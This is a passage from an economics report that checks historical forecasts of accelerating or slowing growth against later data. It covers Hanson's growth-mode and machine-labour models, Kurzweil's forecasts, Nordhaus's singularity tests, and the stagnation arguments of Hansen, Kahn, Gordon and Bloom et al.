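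Hanson used two rules to estimate when the next transition will come. The first is based on how many times world output doubles under one mode before the next begins. The second is based on how many times a mode's own sector doubles while it is dominant. Under the second rule, farming doubled about 7.6 times. If industry also doubles 7.6 times, at 6.3 years per doubling, it will last about 48 years from 2020, which puts the next transition at about 2067.

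| Model and rule | Dates based on earlier human modes | Date based on animal brains |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, doublings of world output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, doublings of world output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the mode's own sector | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson published them. In the CES model, this was because industry had by then added more doublings than either hunting or farming did. The other seven dates span 130 years.

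Counting doublings makes sense only if the size of the economy is related to when a new mode begins. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, people in a larger economy may make more attempts to find one.

Hanson later described how a transition might unfold year by year in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list. If growth were 6% in 2040 and the change were as gradual as the one from farming to industry, the increase in 2041 would be no larger than an ordinary fluctuation. Growth would then be 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Hanson suggested that the cause might be machines that could do almost everything people do, because about 70% of world income pays for human labour. He modelled that case separately.

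The new mode might not last long either. Hanson pointed out that even with a doubling time of two years, twenty doublings would take only forty years. He expected growth to run into physical limits within a few decades of the transition.

### How the forecast changed between versions

The forecast became more extreme as Hanson revised the paper, and by the end of 2000 he was also presenting it more cautiously.

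| Date | Doubling time of the next mode | When it might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| May 2000 | weeks, perhaps as short as two | within a century |
| December 2000 | days, or roughly two weeks or less | within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | within about 70 years |

The 1998 figures are from *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post in which Hanson introduced the idea. In March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he forecast a doubling time of "weeks, not years". In May he wrote that the world "will likely see" such a change. The December conclusion, which Cold Takes quotes, has "could see" instead, and in the abstract Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* quotes a later restatement with a wider range, in which growth speeds up 60- to 250-fold and the economy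 doubles in a week to a month.

Hanson's results depend heavily on a few prehistoric figures, as his data changes in the spring of 2000 show. The March draft still used the older population estimates. Its CES model had two modes before farming, one about ten times as fast as the other, and farming was about 145 times as fast as the mode before it. In April Hanson announced that he had switched to the newer estimates and added animal brains as an earlier mode. In the May tables the tenfold jump is gone and the jump to farming is about 250-fold. If Hanson had used the tenfold jump as a sample for predicting the next mode, it would have given that mode a doubling time of about seven months.

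Hanson had also made a slower forecast, based on the supply of and demand for investment. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), published in the same month as the mailing-list post, estimated that fast growth was roughly a century and a half away. Finney noticed the tension between the two forecasts in 2004. The paper concluded that the world economy is slow to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, which is hard to reconcile with a five-year transition.

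### Predicting the twentieth century from data up to 1900

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to only the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the next hundred years with what happened.

| | Rise in world output, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|
| Additive model | 35-fold |
| CES model | 22-fold |
| DeLong's preferred series | 37-fold |

The additive model did very well. Growth accelerated in the twentieth century, and a forecaster who extended DeLong's growth rate for 1875–1900 would have predicted a 14-fold rise. The CES model did worse because, without the later data, it predicted that industry would take over in about 2060. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

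This is the best evidence in the paper, although it is weaker than a real forecast. Hanson had seen the twentieth century before he chose what kind of model to use. The figure of 37 also includes DeLong's allowance for new goods. The additive model did better here, but its estimates for the next doubling time range from weeks to years. The more precise forecast of about two weeks comes from the CES model, which Hanson preferred and which had missed by a wide margin.

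### How the models have done since 2000

We can now compare the growth rates in Hanson's models with two more decades of data. The comparison below is this report's own calculation from his published constants.

In the CES model, industry's own growth rate is 0.693 / 6.3, or 11% a year, and the old rate is close to zero. When industry takes over in the model, in 2020, total growth is halfway between the two rates, at about 5.5% a year, or 5.7% with the annual compounding used in the rest of this section. Measured growth in 2025 was 3.5%.

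Hanson's data include DeLong's adjustment for new goods, so a fair comparison requires adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to measured growth, assuming new goods have kept adding value at the same pace. The measured figures below come from Roodman's series.

| 2000–2019 | Growth per year | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| CES model | 5.4% | 2.7-fold |
| Additive model | 4.6% | 2.4-fold |
| Measured output | 3.7% | 2.0-fold |
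| Measured output with an allowance for new goods | 4.4% | 2.3-fold |

The additive model has held up quite well, if one accepts the allowance for new goods. The CES model's figures are too high with or without that allowance. A later takeover date, in the early 2050s, would make them match the adjusted figures if the other constants were unchanged. That date is not far from the 2060 that Hanson got from the data up to 1900.

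But moving the date doesn't correct the direction of the trend. The CES model has growth rising steadily, from 3.7% in 1950 to 5.1% in 2000 and 5.8% in 2025, whereas measured growth slowed by about a third after 1973. DeLong's later figures, as reported in the online post *Hyperbolic growth*, also show a slowdown, with output doubling in 15 years up to 1975, in 20 years up to 1995, and more slowly after that. Hanson more recently gave average doubling times of 20 years since 1961 and 24 years since 1980, in the Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*

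Even with a slower industrial mode, another jump would push growth far above the usual threshold for explosive growth. If industry's true doubling time is 20 years, industry is about 45 times as fast as farming. Another 45-fold jump would bring the doubling time down to about five months, and a 250-fold jump to about four weeks. The recent data undermine the precise figure of two weeks, but they are little evidence of whether another jump will happen.

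### What a few transitions can show

The forecast's main weakness is that it rests on few cases. The CES model has three jumps in growth rate, one of them from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting, and only two completed modes of human economic growth.

If every jump is an independent draw from the same distribution, as Hanson assumes, the next jump is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among itself and the three before it. It has a one in four chance of being the largest and a one in four chance of being the smallest, so it has only a 50% chance of falling within the range of the earlier jumps. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore has a 50% chance of being right, and the data put no limit on how far outside it the answer could be.

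Cold Takes points out that there is no strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. Hanson's main defence is that the jumps have been remarkably alike. In the 2004 essay he put them all between 150- and 300-fold. He also argued that he had not picked the transitions to suit the theory, because fire, writing, cities and printing were all important but did not change the growth rate much. He answered the complaint that the forecast is too fantastic by saying that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

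How similar the jumps are depends on the model, though. In the additive model, they are 150-, 270-, 15- and 4-fold. They look alike in the CES model partly because industry's doubling time in that model is 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has never reached.

In the online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that people comparing such models, including Hanson, rarely measure quality of fit systematically. Hanson's method finds the curve closest to the data but has no explicit model of the errors around it. Without one, we cannot say how surprising a given miss would be or how wide a margin to put around a date such as 2020. We also can't easily judge whether the better fit of Hanson's models justifies their five extra constants. The test on data up to 1900 partly answers the objection, since a forecast can be checked without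 an error model, but it is only one test. Roodman tried to supply the missing statistics with his own model.

One commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, wrote that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130 Hanson would be right, but nearly everyone who remembered the forecast would be dead. The CES dates based on earlier human modes would be easier to prove wrong, since the last of them is 2075, but Hanson never committed to one rule.

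In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that his theory implies a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cited new archaeological findings as support. Hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later sites.

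These findings are evidence against a sudden revolution, but they fit a single accelerating curve just as well as a sequence of modes. They also fit poorly with the CES model, which has a sharp transition to farming and a gradual one to industry, whereas the blog post treats the two as similarly smooth. One reader asked Hanson to declare his future tests before seeing the data.

### Falling fertility and a possible pause in innovation

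Hanson now expects a long interruption before any new growth mode. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* (Overcoming Bias, August 2023), he argued that the pace of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy. People find the easiest improvements first, which slows progress, but a richer and more knowledgeable world finds new ones more easily. Within a growth mode these effects roughly cancel out, and growth is exponential. If population falls and the economy shrinks with it, each year adds less and less to past innovation, and progress "grinds to a halt". Hanson drew partly on the economist Charles Jones's model in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), in which living standards can stagnate as population declines.

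He later estimated how much innovation might be left. Suppose the economy doubles every D years until it peaks, and then halves every H years for ever. Its total output after the peak is finite, and proportional to H. An economy that kept growing would produce the same total in T years, where

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson assumed that the peak is 30 years away and that output then falls as fast as population. The speed of that fall depends on birth rates.

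| Children per woman | Years for population to halve | Innovation left, in years at the past pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 | 92 |

At the 24-year doubling time that Hanson used, the world would normally produce 58 to 92 years of innovation over about two and a half to four doublings of output. In 2004 he expected a new growth mode within about seven doublings. The economy might therefore start shrinking before it is large enough for the next transition, if transitions depend on size.

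The estimate is sensitive to the link between population and innovation. One reader objected that historically innovation allowed population to grow, and that better support for inventors could produce more ideas even with a much smaller population. Hanson himself allowed that growth could continue if cheap machines with human-level abilities replaced the missing workers, but he thought it would be "quite a challenge" to build them in time.

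In Nothing Human's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson said he used to expect steady growth for another century or so, followed by faster growth with AI and computer simulations of human brains. He still expects those technologies, but after "a big delay". His rough guess is that civilisation will decline as the Roman Empire did, until groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, become large enough to build the next one a few centuries from now.

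## Forecasts that computers would speed up growth, and William Nordhaus's tests

Hanson's separate model of machine labour shows how cheap computers could cause the next jump in growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expected computers to speed up growth. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, worked out what national statistics should look like if such forecasts were right, then checked the actual statistics.

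### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

In his 1998 paper on investment, Hanson blamed the slow effect of computers partly on the cost of training people who understand both computers and the work they are used for. The model in his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, usually dated to 2001, removes that bottleneck by letting machines supply the labour as well.

Output in the simplest version is

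Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is general technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. L is labour, which can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. Ordinary computers complement workers, so more of them make labour more valuable and wages rise. Intelligent machines are at first too expensive for anyone to buy. Once their price has fallen far enough for their earnings to cover the cost, investors build as many as the economy can use.

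Let a be the growth rate of general technology, n the growth rate of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth is then

before: g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. General technology grows by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. Growth before the change is 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3% a year. Afterwards it is 0.1036 / 0.23, or 45%, so output doubles every 18 months. These are continuous rates, and 45% equals 57% a year with annual compounding.

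The top of the fraction rises fivefold because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The bottom falls by half because the economy can now build labour from its own output, like any other capital. The last two rows below use slower price declines in Hanson's formula to show how much that assumption matters.

| Assumption | Growth after machines take over | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's values | 45% | 18 months |
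| Some jobs stay human, with α at 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| Computer prices halve every five years | 21% | 3.4 years |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

Most of the jump therefore depends on computer prices continuing to fall quickly after machines have replaced workers. Without that rapid fall, replacing every worker would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%. The model also assumes that firms can build and use new machines instantly, and that machines never wear out.

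Other assumptions are cautious. Doubling all the inputs less than doubles output, and technology improves at a fixed rate however large the economy gets. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience instead, the results became extremely sensitive to the human share. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer had a steady growth rate.

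In another version, machines take over jobs one type at a time. If people's advantage over machines is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. This assumes that output per person grows by 22% a year during that time.

In the model, wages rise for a long time and then fall as fast as computer prices. People could still become richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, including the machines.

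Hanson defended such fast growth by citing a median projection from his work on growth modes, in which the economy would start doubling every one to two years in around 2025. Nothing like that happened, which counts against the historical projection but not against the model of machine labour, because the model's equations don't give a date.

### Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and their record

Kurzweil argued that computing improves exponentially, that better technology raises output per worker, and that artificial intelligence would eventually improve itself. He said much less about how fast the economy would grow. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) traces his clearest figure to a January 2001 essay, in which he argued that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. He left the key paragraph out of later reprints.

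Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) forecast continuous economic expansion up to 2009, apart from occasional corrections. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the Singularity in 2045. But its only growth figures were World Bank forecasts for the world, which catch-up growth in China and India had raised. The economist Arnold Kling worked out what Kurzweil's ideas would mean for public finances. In one scenario, output per person would rise more than fivefold by 2025, and by 2040 the national debt would look like "a molehill".

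| Forecast | US record |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil 1999: continuous expansion to 2009 | Recessions in 2001 and 2007–2009, and average growth of about 1.9% a year |
| Kurzweil 2001: growth above 3.5% a year | Above 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, out of the years 2002–2024 |
| Kurzweil 2001: shallow, short recessions | In 2007–2009, the deepest recession since the 1930s up to that time |
| Kurzweil 2005: accelerating productivity | Growth in output per hour fell from about 2.7% a year in 2000–2007 to 1.5% in 2007–2019 |
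| Kling: output per person up fivefold by 2025 | Up about 1.3-fold since 2005 |
| Kling: debt trivial by 2040 | Federal debt held by the public rose from about 35% of GDP in 2005 to about 100% in 2025 |

The two years in which growth exceeded 3.5% give Kurzweil's case little support. FAI attributes growth in 2004 to the start of the housing bubble and growth in 2021 to the recovery from the pandemic. In 2025, growth exceeded an annual rate of 3.5% in most of the quarters for which FAI had data, but it was about 2% for the full year.

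In 2024 Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He attributed this to GDP leaving out most of the value of free digital services. For example, valuing the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at the minimum wage gives $287 billion. He put the benefit of all social media at over $1 trillion.

This is a reasonable complaint about GDP, but the sums are too small to make the forecast correct. The Facebook figure is less than 1.5% of US output in 2020. If all of it had appeared over 15 years, it would have added about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and $1 trillion over the same period would have added about 0.3 points. Unmeasured benefits also can't be taxed, as FAI points out, so they would not reduce the debt.

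### Two ways computers could raise growth

Nordhaus circulated a draft of his paper in September 2015, revised it in January 2017, and published it in 2021. The details below come from the revision, Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. He used "Singularity" to mean a large rise in growth. To date it, he used the point when growth passes 20% a year.

Fast progress in computing doesn't by itself make the whole economy grow fast, because people also need things like food and houses, which can't be made from information. The effect on growth depends on how easily consumers can substitute information for other goods, or firms can substitute it for other inputs.

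On the demand side, suppose there are two products, information and handicrafts, and information gets cheaper much faster. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, people spend a growing share of their income on handicrafts, and overall growth slows towards the handicraft sector's rate. The economist William Baumol made this pattern famous as the "cost disease". If the elasticity is above one, spending shifts towards information and overall growth rises, but it can never exceed the information sector's rate.

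The effect is also slow. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes at a rate of

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

where σ is the elasticity and h₁ and h₂ are the two sectors' rates of productivity growth. With an elasticity of 1.25 and a 10-point gap in productivity growth, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Computers' share of spending would go from 2.0% to about 2.6% in a decade, adding only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

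Nordhaus tested this route on 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Overall, categories with falling relative prices lost a little of their spending share, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information-technology categories gained share as a group, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them.

The supply-side route has no such ceiling. Here information capital replaces labour, and firms make that capital out of output. If capital receives a share θ of income, output grows at

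g = θ × (h + sY/K) + (1 − θ) × n

where h is the rate at which capital becomes more productive, s is the share of output invested, and n is the growth of the labour force. When the elasticity between capital and labour is above one, θ rises towards one. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, then grows at the rate h, so each year's investment adds proportionally more capital than the last. Growth keeps accelerating even though h never changes. Unlike the 1960 population equation, this one doesn't reach infinity on any particular date.

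Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labour force, an h of 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth was modest for decades, then exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth reached 200% a year in year 80, even though labour's share of income was shrinking towards zero. Wages fall in Hanson's model because machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so nobody pays a person more than a machine costs. With Nordhaus's elasticity of 1.25, workers still add something that machines do not, and it becomes more valuable as machines multiply.

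### What the tests found

The 2017 version has six supply-side tests, all using American data that end in 2014 or 2015.

| Sign of approaching fast growth | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative: 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, well below its mid-century peak | None |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive: up by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
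| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive but slow | More than 100 years away |
| Hidden gains from computers appearing in other industries | Negative | None |

The published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), also tests for falling capital goods prices and accelerating wages. According to the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, capital prices outside computing were falling only slowly, and wage growth was slowing. Of the published version's seven tests, five were negative and two pointed to a singularity about a century away.

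Nordhaus got 2100 by extending the trend in capital's share until it reached 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% a year in his simulation. He called this a primitive exercise. Some of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors, neither of which has much to do with computers.

The elasticity of substitution matters most in the theory, but it is also the hardest parameter to estimate from the data. Published estimates for capital and labour range from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if he assumes that technical change favours neither input, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. A rising capital share can mean that machines replace workers easily or that new technology favours capital, and it is hard to tell which from national totals.

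Nordhaus's figures for information capital were above one for most of the period since 1929, but the figure for computers fell to 0.60 in 2000–2015. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later used computers' falling share of spending as evidence for weak links.

The last test in the table addresses a complaint like Kurzweil's. If statisticians had badly underestimated improvements in the computers that airlines use, airlines would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found no general acceleration in productivity between 1987 and 2014. Only computer and electronics manufacturing stood out, with productivity growth of 8% a year.

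That test cannot detect unmeasured gains in products sold directly to consumers. Nordhaus put those purchases at 2.5% of GDP and calculated that missing productivity growth of 10% a year in them would lower measured national productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points, but 2.5% of 10% is 0.25 points. An error that large would matter when productivity is growing by 1% a year, although a constant error would not hide an acceleration.

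In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson noted that the data contradicted four of the six predictions, but he still thought the paper set a good standard. He asked whether anyone could find a simple economic model of a singularity that fit the data better.

### The tests with newer figures

The productivity result has changed the most. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown by about 2% a year since. This recovery only returns growth to about its average since 1947, so the test's result today would be ambiguous instead of negative.

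Capital's share of income is still rising. In the third quarter of 2025, labour received 53.8% of output in the non-farm business sector, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. By Nordhaus's definition, capital received the other 46.2%. If capital's share rises from there at the 0.47 percentage points a year he used, it will reach 80% in about 2097, close to the date he calculated with ten fewer years of data.

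The price of computing hardware has been falling more slowly. Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance of leading AI chips per dollar was improving by about 30% a year, so costs were falling by about 23% a year. In Hanson's formula, that slower decline would reduce growth after the takeover from 45% to about 35%. But Hanson's p should include any saving that makes machine labour cheaper, and better software has reduced the cost of AI much faster than hardware alone would have.

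The share of information capital has probably started to rise faster, since spending on AI hardware is now large enough to support world growth. But a spending boom changes the share slowly, because it is measured against every building and machine already in place, and because computers lose value within a few years. The share was still very far below 80% when Nordhaus measured it.

### How much warning the tests would give

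In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* (2021), Tom Davidson accepted that Nordhaus's results made explosive growth before 2040 less likely. They barely changed his view of the period from 2050 to 2100, because he didn't know how long before explosive growth its signs should appear. A change might appear in national statistics before it appears in GDP, but it should appear even earlier in figures for machine learning alone. Forum commenters made a related criticism, that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology affects growth.

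Nordhaus expected the change to "flash warning signals" long before it arrived. In his model it would, because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is fixed and only slightly above one. The same kind of production function shows how quickly the warning time shrinks if machines are better substitutes for workers. Suppose capital's share of income starts at 40% and effective (quality-adjusted) capital per worker grows by 15% a year.

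| Elasticity | Rise in effective capital per worker before capital's share reaches 80% | Years of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 7,800-fold | 64 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 26 |
| 5 | 9-fold | 16 |

Sixteen years' warning would still be useful. But the elasticity might rise suddenly if machines learned to do jobs that had always needed people, and data from before the change would then be a poor guide to what comes after. In Hanson's version with many job types, machines could take over half of all job types in four years. By the time statisticians had collected and revised the figures, the transition would be well under way.

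Growth rates alone would give even less warning. FAI fitted a standard statistical model to US quarterly growth since late 2020 and found that a quarter of growth at a 5% annual rate would be within the normal range. A quarter at 10% would be strong evidence against the old trend, but growth would already have changed by then.

The reason to look for early signs anyway is that without them, a forecast cannot be checked until its date arrives, and any disappointing year can be explained away as too early. Davidson thought the rapid growth of machine learning might be an early sign, but noted that many small industries grow fast for a time without changing national growth.

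Forecasters who expect a sudden takeover can still name an early sign to watch for. In Hanson's model, investors start replacing workers when a machine that can do the whole job costs no more than the wages it would save. Researchers can compare machine costs with wages for each occupation, years before the replacements add up to a change in GDP.

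## The forecasts that growth will slow or end

Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was about to speed up and mostly found none. Many economists expect it to slow. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, survey existing projections and find general agreement that growth in world output per person will keep slowing over the coming decades. Such forecasts have a long history, and the older ones can now be checked.

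### Alvin Hansen and secular stagnation

The Harvard economist Alvin Hansen introduced the phrase "secular stagnation" in a speech to American economists in December 1938. US output had fallen by more than 25% between 1929 and 1933, and after four years of recovery the economy had slipped back into recession (Andolfatto 2016, *Alvin Hansen's Secular Stagnation*). Hansen wanted to explain why recoveries were ending before everyone had a job.

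In the published speech, *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), Hansen blames a shortage of things to invest in. People do not spend all their income on consumption. Unless investment fills the gap, firms cannot sell everything a fully employed workforce would produce, so they employ fewer people. Opportunities to invest had come from new inventions, new territory and growing populations, which need more houses, power stations and water mains.

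Hansen roughly estimated how much investment depended on population growth. US output had grown by nearly 4% a year before the First World War, and a little over half of that growth came from a larger workforce. Since capital had grown about as fast as output, he attributed about 60% of American investment in the late nineteenth century to population growth, and about 40% in western Europe. He thought population growth and new territory together might account for half of all investment in the nineteenth century.

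Both sources seemed to be declining. The frontier had closed. The US population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s but was now growing half as fast, and forecasters expected it to gain only about a third of that number in the 1940s. The remaining source was new technology, but Hansen saw no new industry comparable to railways or cars.

He did not think that invention was over. He calculated that a country with a constant population could keep raising income per person at the old rate with half the old investment. He worried that this drop in investment would leave many people out of work.

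The forecast failed within a decade or so. The US population grew by about 19 million in the 1940s and 28 million in the 1950s. US unemployment averaged less than 5% in both the 1950s and the 1960s, and world output grew faster than ever before. Backhouse and Boianovsky's *Secular stagnation* reports that economists used Hansen's phrase more and more until 1950 and then largely dropped it.

Hansen's reasoning was more sensible than his forecast's record suggests. *Economic impossibilities for our grandchildren?* (O'Rourke 2016) finds that it made sense in its historical setting. Hansen also recommended public investment as a remedy, and governments spent far more after the war than before it, so the postwar boom is not a clean test of his forecast. But he misjudged population growth and technology, two of his three sources of investment. Demographers failed to foresee the baby boom, and new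 technology was already arriving. The economic historian Alexander Field later called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century.

### Herman Kahn's levelling-off

Herman Kahn, founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, expected growth to slow because people would become rich enough to stop wanting more. He set out this view in *The Next 200 Years* (1976), which he wrote with William Brown and Leon Martel partly to answer warnings that resources would soon run out. The book's abstract describes growth continuing well into the twenty-first century and then reaching a worldwide plateau of affluence.

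The curve would flatten because billions of people would choose to have fewer children and eventually "not to work so hard to increase their income", as the Hudson Institute put it. They would instead spend their time on what Kahn called quaternary activities, which people do for their own sake. The blog post *Herman Kahn's Great Transition* (2018) lists examples from the book such as games, painting, gourmet cooking and "demanding religions".

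The plateau was still far above the output of the time. A Spanish-language article, *El siglo XXI no es motivo de desesperacion* (1975), describes a world of about 15 billion people producing $20,000 each, for a gross world product of $300 trillion. It allows for the total being too high or too low by a factor of three. In the book, output per person rises from $1,300 to $20,000 by 2176, an average of only 1.4% a year. In *Introduction to World Economic Development*, the opening of a sequel, Kahn lowered the plateau from more than 50 times the output of the time to 20 or 30 times.

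It is too early to check the plateau forecast, but Kahn and Martel, two of the book's authors, had already made nearer-term forecasts. *Hudson Standard World #1* (1974) projected gross world product of about $10 trillion in 1985 and $15–20 trillion in 2000, in 1974 dollars. It put 1974 output per person at $1,250, or $5 trillion in total for four billion people. The measured figures below use Maddison's estimates.

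| Rise since 1974 | Output, forecast | Output, measured | Output per person, forecast | Output per person, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1985 | 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.15-fold |
| To 2000 | 3- to 4-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.5-fold |

Kahn and Martel, who are remembered for predicting a slowdown, were much too optimistic about growth. They described their figures as a "surprise-free" projection to provoke discussion, not a firm prediction, but their errors were large. They expected growth to reach perhaps 6% a year in the decade after 1975 and to decline from 1985 onwards. Growth had already slowed after 1973, when most of the world was still poor, and it has not declined steadily since 1985. The 3.5% recorded in 2025 is close to the average since 1973.

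*Herman Kahn's Great Transition* calls the book's predictions "outstandingly accurate", citing falling birth rates, cheap raw materials and the shift to services. Kahn deserves credit for predicting those, but they are not evidence for the new part of his forecast, that affluence slows growth.

Kahn thought that growth would end long before it met a physical limit. Waste heat is one such limit. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, cites a calculation that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, waste heat would boil the surface of the Earth in about 400 years, even if all the energy were clean. Energy use on Earth therefore cannot grow for ever, but this limit has little bearing on the next century, and output can grow faster than energy use if each unit of output needs less energy.

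### Robert Gordon and the great inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the most important inventions can happen only once. Electric light, running water, the car and modern medicine transformed American life between 1870 and 1970. Changes such as piping water into homes and replacing horses in cities cannot be repeated. Passenger travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, but has hardly become faster since 1958.

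Gordon asks audiences whether they would rather keep everything invented before 2002, including indoor toilets, or keep everything invented since but give up running water. The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* reports that audiences laugh because the first choice is so obviously better. The experiment shows how valuable the older inventions are, but it is a weaker guide to growth because it compares ten years of inventions with those of all earlier history.

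The productivity figures are better evidence. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon finds that total factor productivity grew about a third as fast after 1970 as it had between 1920 and 1970. Computers sped up its growth from 1994 to 2004, but it then slowed again.

Gordon also expects what he calls headwinds to slow growth. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon 2012) lists six: demography, education, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and debt. For example, ageing reduces the share of people who work, and the share of young people finishing school cannot rise for ever. If innovation continued at its pace of the two decades before 2007, Gordon expected these headwinds to cut long-run growth to half or less of the 1.9% a year recorded since 1860. His 2016 book forecasts that output per person will grow by 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040, and output per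 hour by 1.2%.

The table compares this with output per person calculated from the US national accounts.

| US output per person | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Gordon's forecast, 2015–2040 | 0.8% |
| Measured, 2007–2024 | 1.2% |
| Measured, 2015–2024 | 1.8% |
| Measured, 2019–2024 | 1.8% |

The first few years of data supported Gordon's forecast. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) compared quarters with the same unemployment rate, because recessions and recoveries distort comparisons over short periods. By this measure, growth in total US output fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016. Population grew by about 0.8% a year in the later period, so output per person grew by about 0.6%.

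Output per person has since grown by about 1.8% a year, roughly twice as fast as the 2016 forecast. A recovery from recession cannot explain this, because unemployment was low in both 2019 and 2024. Output per person had already risen by about 17% by 2024, so the forecast will come true only if growth averages less than 0.3% a year from then until 2040. Output per hour has also grown faster than forecast. This is not a new boom, because 1.8% is almost exactly the American average since 1820. Gordon was right that the revival of 1994–2004 had ended, but growth has not so far settled at half its old rate as he predicted.

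The argument about inventions is also weak because, as Hansen's speech shows, people can list the great inventions of the past but not those of the future. ITIF's *No More Growth?* (2012) contrasts Gordon with Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, who expected strong productivity growth. Comparing lists of inventions could not settle their disagreement.

### The rising cost of new ideas

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured more systematically how much research it takes to produce a given amount of progress. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

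Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Chipmakers kept up this pace by hiring far more researchers. The research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the accounts of individual firms. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s and 2010s, while productivity growth fell somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell about 41-fold, or roughly 5% a year.

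Evidence from single products matters because the national figures have another explanation. If the number of products grows with the number of researchers, each product may get the same amount of research as before, and ideas for improving it need not be getting harder to find. Moore's law follows one product, so this explanation cannot account for the fall in research productivity there.

The results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling the count meant adding 2,300 more, while doubling it on today's chips means adding tens of billions. Research productivity has risen enormously if it is measured in transistors added per researcher, but percentages are still the right measure for asking whether exponential growth can last.

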